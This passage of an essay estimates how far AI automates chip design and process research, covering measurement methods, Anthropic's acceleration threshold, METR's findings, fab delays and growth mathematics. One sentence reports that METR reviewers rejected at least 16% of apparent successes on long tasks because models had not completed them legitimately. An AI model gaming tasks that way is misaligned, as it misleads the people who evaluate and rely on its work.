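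People made the large decisions. They chose to build an inference chip, designed its architecture around OpenAI's own workloads, and picked the manufacturing partners. According to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, the models started from components that engineers had already optimised, and engineers reviewed the results. OpenAI also chose an established AMD processor to run alongside the chip, to avoid unnecessary risk. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, called that choice "pragmatic" in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*.

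OpenAI expected to have a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place in 2026 and greater capacity in 2027 (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). A second generation is well into development. The first generation reached tape-out in November 2025, so its circuits show what AI could do in 2025. The AMD results are a better guide to what AI could do in late 2026.

### What benchmarks measure

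Benchmarks could show how fast AI is improving at chip design before the chips are manufactured, but the early ones were too easy. VerilogEval asks for single modules of under 100 lines. In a 2025 talk, Mark Ren of Nvidia said that AI passed more than 70% of VerilogEval's problems but only 10% to 40% of those in CVDP, a set closer to production work. No system had solved any of the hardest problems in a third benchmark, RealBench. Those scores predate every model released in 2026, so they are weak evidence of current ability.

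Newer benchmarks cover more of the job. Wang lists HWE-Bench, in which a model must repair bugs in real hardware projects, and CLOSER-Bench, in which it must take a design through specification, logic and layout on a fixed budget. Wang notes that their tasks and evaluation methods differ too much to rank the benchmarks or combine their results.

In its own November 2026 tests, OpenAI compared successive models on two small open-source RISC-V processors. In the first task, each model received the existing code and had to increase the number of instructions per second. In the second, it received written requirements and designed the core itself. A design scored zero if it gave a wrong output in simulation or took up more than 16 times the original area. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, had the highest average on the first task for both processors. All five models scored higher on the second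 task than on the first.

That last result is surprising, because designing a processor sounds harder than improving one. OpenAI's partial explanation is that a model starting from written requirements can leave out features of the original, such as performance counters, that do not help on the test. OpenAI also says that a tighter area limit and timing checks after layout would make the test more like production work. A score of 1 represents the best design OpenAI observed, not a human engineer's work. The tests therefore show that newer models are better than older ones, but not how close they are to researcher parity.

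### Process technology and lithography

One well-documented use of computing in chip factories is computational lithography. The features on a modern chip are so small that light blurs them, so engineers distort the pattern on the photomask until the blurred image comes out right. Calculating these distortions takes enormous amounts of computation. According to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, Nvidia's cuLitho software lets 500 of its H100 systems replace 40,000 conventional servers, and TSMC uses it in production. Processing a mask used to take two weeks and now takes a night.

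This is a feedback loop, because Nvidia's chips help TSMC make the next chips. But most of the gain comes from running the calculation on faster hardware, and engineers still have to develop the manufacturing process that uses the mask.

The second use is inspection. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, has installed more than 1,500 systems that use machine learning to tell real defects on a wafer from harmless noise. The technique, image recognition with neural networks, has been standard for over a decade. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* calls manufacturing the part of the chip industry where AI is most mature, because a factory can quickly measure whether a line is the right width or a defect is real, which gives the software fast and accurate feedback.

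That argument applies to running an existing process. Developing a new one means choosing materials, inventing steps and running trial wafers, and neither cuLitho nor defect inspection does any of that. Chipmakers guard their processes, so AI may do more of this research than the public evidence suggests. That evidence is also weaker than the evidence for chip design, because it is mainly suppliers' figures repeated in a blog post.

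### Automated, assisted and untouched stages

The table gives a rough estimate for each stage of hardware research in late 2026.

| Stage | What machines do | What people do | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | Work out the architecture of some small designs | Choose the product, the goals and the structure of large chips | Mostly human |
| Logic | Write small processors and improve circuits in commercial chips | Direct the work on large chips and approve changes | Automated for small designs, assisted for large ones |
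| Verification | Write and run tests, trace bugs, prove that circuits match | Decide what to check and when a design is safe to manufacture | Assisted |
| Layout | Place blocks, route wires and tune settings | Set targets and approve results | Largely automated |
| Mask calculation and defect inspection | Compute mask patterns and classify defects | Develop the methods and act on the results | Largely automated |
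| New manufacturing processes | Little that companies have made public | Plan trials, run wafers and interpret the measurements | Probably mostly human |

The table is hard to reduce to one number for comparison with the 20% threshold, partly because the two most automated stages, routing and mask calculation, hardly count. Engineers handed most of that work to computers long ago.

Published speed-ups are also a poor guide to how much of hardware design machines do. Synopsys has reported speed-ups of up to 50 times in writing and checking logic, and Cadence and Siemens have announced similar tools. Wang argues that nobody can multiply or compare these figures, because each supplier chose its own task, starting point and standard for an acceptable result.

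Krishna and colleagues note that common estimates put verification at more than half of a chip project's spending, so a machine that did all the other stages would still do less than half of the work, measured by cost. The threshold also covers process technology as well as chip design. If each made up half of hardware research, and machines did nothing in process technology, they would need to do 40% of chip design to reach 20% overall.

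Suppose, for illustration, that chip design is half of hardware research, and that verification accounts for 50% of the cost of chip design, logic and layout for 40%, and specification for 10%. If machines have taken over a tenth of the human work in logic and layout and a twentieth of verification, they do about 3% of hardware research. If they have taken over half of logic and layout and a quarter of verification, they do about 16%. Public evidence cannot rule out either case. Narrowing the range would require records of how engineers at companies such as Nvidia, AMD and TSMC spend their time, and how that has changed since they began using AI agents.

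## How to tell that the threshold has been reached

Nobody outside the chip companies can tell whether machines do 3% of hardware research or 16%. AI companies' research on their own software is easier to study because Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how they use AI, and Anthropic has let outsiders examine some of its internal records.

These figures measure different things. Ability is what machines could do, use is what they actually do, and effect is how much that use speeds up progress. An AI system that could design a good chip, but that no company has tried, has ability only. If every engineer at Nvidia used AI all day and the next chip still took as long as the last one, there would be use without effect.

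### Test scores and task length

The simplest way to measure ability is to give AI systems and experts the same problems. In AI research the results are uneven. According to company reports that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the best models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025.

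Scores can mislead because test designers prefer problems whose answers a computer can check, and a model may have seen similar problems in training. A good test for chip design would use unpublished designs, judge them after layout, and compare the model with human engineers who have the same tools. OpenAI's processor tests compared its models only with one another. A test for process technology could have machines predict the results of factory trials that a chipmaker has run but kept private.

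METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time human experts took to do it. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, this puts easy and hard tests on one scale. Ordinary test scores don't provide a common scale, because models soon get nearly everything right and researchers have to switch to a harder test.

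Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimate that the best public models in early 2026 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about 12 hours, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 61 hours. The models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the models had not completed them legitimately.

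Reliability matters a great deal for chips. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each task would complete ten tasks in a row only about one time in nine, unless something caught its mistakes. A hardware version of METR's measure would need tasks from real chip projects, records of how long engineers took on them, and the success rate a company would demand before tape-out. It would also have to count waiting time. If engineers spend two hours planning a trial wafer and then wait six weeks for the factory, that would count as a two-hour task under METR's method.

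### The share of work that AI does

Chan and colleagues report two measures of AI use at Anthropic. AI's share of approved code had passed 80% by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. So AI was writing most of the code while people still supervised most of the work closely.

AI's share of output can rise even if it takes over none of the work people already do. Suppose a company's engineers write 100 programs a year, and AI adds 400 small ones that nobody would otherwise have written. AI then writes 80% of the programs, but the engineers do as much work as before.

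Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. The Decoder reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, and that Anthropic says this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has studied what the eightfold figure implies about research. If other work strictly limits output and takes half of an engineer's time, for example, even instant coding would only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work sped up too, or that much of the extra code was worth less. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his model.

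Lines of Verilog would be an even worse measure of hardware research, because most of the cost of a chip project is in verification. A better measure would list every task in a project, weight each by how much of engineers' time it took before AI, and record whether people or AI do it now. The list would also need new tasks as they appear, since larger chips have always created new work for people.

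### How much faster researchers work

The usual way to find out how much AI speeds up researchers is to ask them. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent said Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. By October, staff using the company's strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Technical workers in a METR survey reported much smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times.

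People are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, they expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Those tools are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The programmers' mistake about whether AI had sped them up is still a reason to distrust surveys on the question.

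Trials have become harder to run as AI has improved. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment, the sample was missing many of the tasks on which programmers expected AI to help most. METR attributed this mainly to programmers' rising expectations of AI, though it had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It concluded that its new estimate was probably too low.

A hardware trial could assign similar blocks of the same chip to teams with and without AI, and time each team from specification until its block passes verification. Measuring only the time a designer saves on one step would not show whether the whole process got faster, because the block may then wait for someone to check it.

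### Taking away the machines, then the people

A removal test compares how much progress would slow with only a tenth of the machine labour and how much it would slow with only a tenth of the human researchers. This measures how much research depends on each. Yudkowsky's question about Intel's engineers working on ten-year-old computers was a version of the machine half of this test.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same idea to give the survey answers a precise meaning. If AI makes a company's staff four times as productive, the company should be equally happy to keep AI or to lose it completely and have everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. As for losing human researchers, Chan and colleagues think AI progress would probably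 slow dramatically with a tenth as many.

The two halves together can measure the automated share, f. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, $M^{f} L^{1-f}$, cutting machine labour to a tenth slows research by a factor of $10^{f}$, and cutting human labour to a tenth slows it by a factor of $10^{1-f}$, so the product of the two slowdowns is ten. If human work is harder to replace than in this formula, the product is more than ten.

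| How the work fits together | Slowdown with a tenth of the machines | Slowdown with a tenth of the people | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, machines do 10% | 1.3 times | 7.9 times | 10 |
| Cobb-Douglas, machines do 20% | 1.6 times | 6.3 times | 10 |
| Cobb-Douglas, machines do 80% | 6.3 times | 1.6 times | 10 |
| Strict chain, machine steps take 20% of the time | 2.8 times | 8.2 times | 23 |
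| Strict chain, machine steps take 50% of the time | 5.5 times | 5.5 times | 30 |

Hardware research alone has reached the 20% threshold if losing machines would slow it by more than about 1.6 times, and if that slowdown multiplied by the slowdown from losing people is close to ten. A product of 20 or 30 would mean that the 20% threshold does not apply, because people's tasks are a bottleneck for the machines. At researcher parity, losing people would hardly slow research at all.

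Engineers who have relied on AI for years may be out of practice, so a short test would exaggerate how much they need it. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had not written any code for about five months. A hardware test should also leave older design software in place, because a modern chip project would stop without software to place gates and route wires, just as it would have 20 years ago.

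No company is likely to give up nine-tenths of its AI or its staff to find out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest less disruptive methods. Companies could randomly give some teams extra researchers, AI labour or computing power. They could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Company accounts could provide another estimate of f. If a company divides its research budget as efficiently as possible, an input's share of the spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises with 1% more of that input. For machine labour, that percentage is f in the Cobb-Douglas formula. If Nvidia and TSMC disclosed what share of their research budgets they spent on running AI researchers, that share would be a rough estimate of f. It would partly reflect managers' beliefs about AI, and a company that was slow to adopt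 AI would spend too little on it. Even AI companies publish almost nothing about this spending, although OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

### When progress keeps itself going

A large speed-up can still fade. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimated how much AI must add to research for software progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and followed the loop through three links:

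1. More research effort produces better algorithms. Both have been growing about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more effort makes algorithms 1% more efficient.
2. Better algorithms produce more capable models. A 1% gain in efficiency should help as much as 1% more training computation, which raises the index by about 0.065 points.
3. More capable models add to research effort. The size of this link, x, is the percentage that one extra index point adds.

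Suppose research effort rises by 1%. The index then rises by 0.065 points, which adds 0.065x per cent to research effort. If that is more than 1%, each turn of the loop brings a larger gain than the one before. This requires

$$x > \frac{1}{0.065} \approx 15$$

Each point must therefore make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so Anthropic would have needed a gain that large from switching to Opus 4.8.

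Cunningham and colleagues estimated the true figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the time of the earlier model, and used the fourfold gain from Anthropic's survey for the later one. Compounded over 16 points, a gain of 9% per point comes to about fourfold, while 15% per point would have come to more than ninefold.

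The 9% figure is probably too high for the period, because the gain was self-reported and people's labour is only one input to research. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and an average over 16 points doesn't show the gain at the end. Anthropic's staff reported twice the gain from the strongest internal model in October 2026 as from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% per point, a doubling takes about five points, so if the newer model scored less than five points higher and the staff were right, the loop had passed the threshold.

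The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it uses a 2024 estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Research effort has probably grown faster since AI agents began to do some of the work. If 1% more effort now brings only 0.5% better algorithms, the threshold rises to 31%.

A similar calculation for chips gives a much lower threshold. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that 1% more research effort improves hardware by about 5%, so each index point would have to make hardware research only about 3% more productive. Forethought estimates that doubling the effort spent on thinking alone gives three doublings of chip technology, which puts the threshold at about 5%. Both thresholds assume that companies train new models on the better chips straight away and keep their budgets constant. Nobody has measured how much an extra point adds to hardware research, and points earned by solving software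 and mathematics problems may help little in a chip factory.

### Anthropic's official threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold of this kind. It calls for stronger precautions once AI can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large research teams. For now, the company tests for this only in AI research, and meeting either of two conditions is enough to reach the threshold.

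The first criterion is that Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. An earlier version required only that AI could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher.

The other condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the quickest sustained period before AI helped. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, which excludes a single jump to a faster but steady pace.

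"Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined gain of nine times. At double speed, the combined gain would be 81 times. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times more efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic therefore warns in the policy that doubling researchers' productivity is a different and easier target. The policy's earlier wording could have meant either, and Anthropic clarified it in April 2026 after comments from readers.

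Events in the second half of 2026 showed how hard it is to apply such a rule. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces these events through Anthropic's documents. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than two times. METR, which had read the private version of the report, calculated from its figures that the acceleration was 1.97 times. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

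On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model had probably not met the threshold by itself. The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second about where the research is heading.

Expectations are worth counting because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has finished, and Anthropic has admitted that it once missed an acceleration until it had already happened. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

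A similar rule for chips would need a baseline for hardware progress without AI, which is hard to establish because design software has helped for decades. It would have to separate better chips from greater production, since the computing power sold each quarter can also rise when factories expand. It would also need a forecast, because measured improvements would arrive even later than in software.

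### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up its own development. From mid-August to late October, METR examined scores for unreleased models, computing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The blogger thezvi quotes its main conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

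METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speedup.

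According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. People still directed the work, and AI sped it up mainly as an assistant.

METR considered the staff's reports of 12-fold gains very weak evidence, but a 12-fold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose people's labour makes up a third of research effort, in line with a 2024 estimate of researchers' share of training costs that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If labour becomes 12 times as productive and nothing else changes, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives 2.3 times as much research effort. If half of all progress comes from algorithms and the other half from computing power that grows at its old pace, overall progress is then about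 1.6 times as fast.

METR's estimate may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which are probably the ones AI improves at fastest, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if further automation speeds up research more. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the study.

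The public also has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

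### Why the dates can be years apart

AI sped up Anthropic's progress before it could replace all of the company's researchers, so a company that waited for full replacement would have missed the acceleration. By October 2026, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Yet in November, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all its researchers at a competitive cost. METR (2026) had warned in May that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

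Use can also come before effect. In the 2025 trial, programmers finished tasks more slowly when they could use AI.

 

Regulation, slow adoption or cost can keep an ability unused for years. The machine engineer that cost $40 million a year was highly capable from the start, but the company didn't switch to machines for 14 years.

Hardware adds a further delay between using AI and seeing its effect. OpenAI's engineers started using AI on Jalapeño's circuits in early 2025, but most of the chips will arrive in late 2027, almost three years later. Anyone measuring the hardware loop in 2026 by the speed of installed chips would miss almost all of AI's contribution to Jalapeño, which design records and tape-outs would show much sooner.

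## Physical delays after machines match researchers

Even if machines designed a new chip in an afternoon, a factory would still need months to make it. The speed argument omits this delay because it assumes that only thinking takes time. If machines matched human researchers, human thinking would no longer set the pace of hardware research. Whether that would be enough for an intelligence explosion depends on how long the remaining steps, such as manufacturing, take.

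### What faster thinking does not shorten

Making a chip can take up to 1,400 steps. According to the trade site EMSNow, a factory needs about 12 weeks to process an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for an advanced one, and a customer may wait 26 weeks for the finished chip. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical processing time of 120 days for 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation in production.

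Manufacturing experiments run at the same pace. If a full run takes 120 days, process engineers can fit only three runs into a year when each builds on the results of the last. They can try many settings at once on different wafers, but a trial that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it. EMSNow estimates that tuning a process until it yields enough good chips takes around 24 weeks. A machine that interpreted every measurement instantly would save the days engineers spend on analysis, but the wafers would still take as long to make.

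Some improvements need new equipment. ASML's latest lithography machines, called High-NA, print finer patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. When Intel received one in Oregon, Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* reported that 250 engineers would need about six months to install it. Braun's *High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months* reports that they finished in just under five, and then had to calibrate it. According to van Gerven's *Shipment of ASML’s high-NA tools to start “within a few months”* (2025), ASML's chief executive has said that it typically takes 12 to 18 months from the first shipments of production models to prove a new type of machine ready for mass production. Inventing the machine takes far longer. Ord lists designing a successor to EUV lithography among the loops that take decades.

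The gain from each new manufacturing process is also modest. TSMC began high-volume production at 2 nanometres in late 2025, and its next major process, A14, will follow in 2028 after trial production in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). A14 should use 25–30% less power at the same speed, which means 33–43% more work from the same energy. At this pace, efficiency would roughly double in about five years, or two such steps.

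Factories take longest. In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output (Nenni, 2026, *TSMC to Elon Musk*). Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* cites estimates by the construction company Exyte that building a factory takes 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, where permits take longer and crews do not work around the clock. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, broke ground in September 2023, received its first EUV machine in December 2024, processed its first wafers in June 2025 and plans mass production for 2027 (Converge Digest, 2025).

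Spending more can increase the number of factories being built at once without making any of them faster to build. In September 2026 Cliff Hou, a senior vice president at TSMC, said the company had 17 factories under construction in Taiwan and five or six abroad, compared with a total of four or five at a time in the past. UDN's *AI需求半年翻近倍 台積電侯永清：建廠速度提升5倍仍追不上* describes this as a fivefold increase in building speed, but each factory still takes years. Hou said even this could not meet demand, because construction workers were scarce and equipment makers could not double their output overnight.

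The last delay is training, and Chan and colleagues estimate that a large training run takes three months or more. The hardware loop can skip this step if the same model runs faster on the new chips, which is all the speed argument requires. Developers can also train an existing model further instead of starting again, though nobody knows how much they can improve it this way.

The table adds up these figures for four ways of completing a turn of the hardware loop. It assumes that machines do all the thinking instantly, that ASML has already invented any new machine, and that people still do the physical work.

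| Route | What remains | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|
| New design, existing manufacturing process | Make the chips | About 6 months |
| New design, then a new AI model trained on the chips | Make the chips, train the model | About 9 months |
| New manufacturing process with new lithography machines | Prove the machines, make the chips | 1.5 to 2 years |
| New factory | Build it and bring it up to full output | 3 to 5 years |

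The six months in the first row is the wait for the first chips, and large numbers take longer. OpenAI's Jalapeño reached tape-out in November 2025, but most of its output will come in late 2027. Bulk delivery will come about 33 months after the first logic code, and instant design would have cut that only to 24. The effect of parity therefore depends partly on whether a small first batch is enough to speed up research. It might be, because a company could give its first few thousand new chips to its machine hardware researchers before serving customers.

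### Ord's theorem

A better chip design doesn't speed up machine researchers until they are running on the finished chip. Solomonoff's equations instead treat the hardware loop as continuous, so every improvement speeds up research as soon as someone thinks of it. Ord worked out how growth changes when it happens in discrete steps.

Let $A_n$ be the machines' capability after n turns of the loop, and let f(A) be the improvement that one turn adds when capability is A. Then

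$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

Each turn adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite after any finite number of turns, however fast f grows. If f(A) is A², the continuous version of the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. With turns of equal length, capability grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially, but it never reaches infinity.

Capability can become infinite by a given date only if the loop completes infinitely many turns before then. The generation time of the nth turn, $T_n$, must therefore shrink quickly enough that the sum of all the generation times is finite. If every turn takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many turns fit before any date, so capability can't become infinite.

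Even if turn times shrink towards zero, the loop may never complete infinitely many turns. Turns of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to four years, so infinitely many would fit into that time. Turns of 1 year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum eventually passes any number. It passes 10 years after about 12,000 turns and 20 years after about 270 million, even though the loop would be turning very fast by then.

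Ord calls the requirement that the total stay finite the Zeno condition, because it decides when infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. His other requirement, the boundlessness condition, is that capability must eventually pass every level. A loop in which each turn adds half as much as the one before would fail, because capability would approach a ceiling. The theorem combines the two. Capability reaches infinity at a definite date if, and only if,

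$$\sum_{n} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n} \left(A_{n+1} - A_n\right) = \infty$$

Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord gives the example of a loop that multiplies capability by $2^A$ each turn, while its turns shorten as 1/n. Its capability soon becomes astronomical but never reaches infinity. A loop that adds only 1/n to capability on turn n does reach infinity if its turns shorten slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$.

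Chip generations overlap because companies work on several designs at once. OpenAI, for example, was developing its second chip before it had delivered the first in any quantity. Overlapping projects bring out new chips more often, but each improvement still takes as long to reach the researchers. Ord covers this case with a continuous equation in which today's progress depends on the machines' capability some time ago. With a fixed delay, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time.

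### Moravec's speed-up condition

The roboticist Hans Moravec had found much of the mathematics earlier. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of its computers, and assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to V. He first supposed that speed rises exponentially with knowledge, which makes both infinite at a definite date. He thought this too optimistic, since new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it, so he weakened the link between knowledge and speed to see when the infinity would disappear.

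The infinity was surprisingly hard to remove. If speed rises in proportion to knowledge (V = W), growth is only exponential, but if speed rises as the square of knowledge (V = W²), the infinity returns, for the same reason as in Ord's theorem. If computers of the nth generation are n times as fast as the first, the waits between generations shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, and their total grows without limit. If they are n² times as fast, the waits shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9, and their total is about 1.64 times the first wait.

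Moravec looked for the exact border in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). Growth at a rate of x(1 + log x) is doubly exponential without an infinity, and squaring the bracket brings the infinity back. As Ord states the resulting condition, computers of the nth generation must be faster than the first by more than

$$n \,\log n \,\log\log n \cdots$$

Moore's law, which multiplies speed by a constant factor in each generation, easily satisfies Moravec's condition. Chips would satisfy it even if they improved much more slowly than they have in the past. But his equations include only the time that computers spend thinking, and faster computers do not make wafers move through a factory any faster.

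### The speed schedule with a three-month floor

In the original schedule, hardware doubles in speed after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on. Suppose each turn of the loop takes at least three months. The fourth doubling already takes three months in the original schedule, so it still ends 3.75 years after the start, when hardware is 16 times as fast as it was. In the next three months, the original schedule fits infinitely many more doublings, but the three-month minimum allows only one.

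From then on every doubling takes three months, so speed rises 16-fold a year. Hardware is 32 times as fast after four years, 512 times after five and 8,192 times after six. Human researchers doubling speed every two years would have made hardware only 8 times as fast after six years. Growth with the floor is far faster than that, but speed is still finite at every date.

The length of the floor matters a great deal, as the next table shows.

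| Shortest possible turn | Time to 1,000 times the starting speed | Time to 1 million times |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Just under 4 years | Just under 4 years |
| 3 months | 5.25 years | 7.75 years |
| 6 months | 7 years | 12 years |
| 1 year | 11 years | 21 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 40 years |

The first chips of a new design now take roughly six months to arrive. Bulk delivery takes closer to two years, and with a two-year delay the machines would do no better than the human researchers they replaced.

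The schedule assumes that machines finish the research for one doubling and then wait for the chips, but they might be able to keep researching in the meantime. After 3.75 years they think 16 times as fast as people, so three months gives them four subjective years, enough for two doublings at the argument's rate of one every two subjective years. If the next chip used both, hardware would be 64 times as fast at the four-year mark. The next three months would give the machines 16 subjective years, enough for eight more doublings, and hardware would be about 16,000 times as fast at 4.25 years.

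This growth is faster than exponential, even though every turn takes three months and speed is finite at every date. Ord argues that such growth usually results when each turn can add a larger proportion than the last and the time per turn cannot shrink to zero. Earlier models left it out because they used an equation in which faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity at a finite date.

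For chips, however, the example requires machines to design eight generations ahead without testing any in between. That might work for circuits and layouts, which software can simulate well, but it would probably fail in manufacturing, where engineers learn whether a step works by trying it.

### Can the delays be avoided or shortened?

Forethought points out that a factory can often start printing a new chip design immediately, whereas an improvement to ASML's machines has to wait until somebody builds and installs the improved machines. Machine researchers could therefore start with chip designs for existing factories.

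Those factories have little spare capacity. At the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona factory in 2026, Wei joked that he had no more wafers to share with his customers, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. A full factory can still replace an old design with a new one, which could soon make up most of the computing power in service. If AI chip shipments keep growing 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates they have since 2024, about 60% of all AI computing power would be less than a year old. Better design can make each wafer more valuable, but it cannot add many wafers until new factories open. Experiments also become more expensive, because trial wafers displace chips that customers are waiting for.

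Delays may shrink too. A wafer that goes through 1,400 steps in 120 days spends about two hours on each, mostly waiting in front of machines, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. Factory owners accept the queues because idle machines are very expensive. Rapidus promises to process wafers in 50 days and urgent batches in 15, or about 15 minutes per step. These are targets, since it has not begun mass production. But it measured working transistors 12 days after starting its first batch, which suggests that part of a test can already go very quickly. A company that put speed first could probably cut the wait several-fold with existing technology.

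Elon Musk wants to design, print, package and test chips in one building at Terafab, a chip project of SpaceX and Tesla. It would test about ten designs a year, or one about every five weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Wants Tesla, SpaceX To Test 10 Chip Designs A Year*. Musk says that two years from the start of design to volume production is fast for a major chip. He also says "I have no idea how to make chips, but we'll figure it out." Terafab aims to start volume production in the third quarter of 2028. The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* notes that his companies have missed earlier deadlines.

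Machine researchers could also work on shortening the delays. In Forethought's fastest scenario, the software loop runs first and improves AI so much within months that new technology shortens the other delays before the hardware loop gets going. Forethought thinks it conceivable that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more and better chips, could eventually double every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace. Its evidence for chip production is that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days. Forethought concedes that a fly's brain, unlike a chip, cannot run arbitrary programs. The example is good evidence that physics allows some kinds of computing matter to multiply quickly, but weak evidence that silicon factories could.

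Shortening the turns at a steady rate would help less than it might seem. If the first turn takes two years and each turn is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many turns would take 20 years in total. That satisfies the Zeno condition, but 10 of those years pass before the seventh turn ends. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. He expects growth to accelerate while machines are shortening the turns, then continue at a fast, steady exponential rate, and finally level off as the technology nears its limits.

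### How much better chips can get

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that chip technology could improve about a millionfold, measured in calculations per joule of energy. The ceiling is Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. One joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

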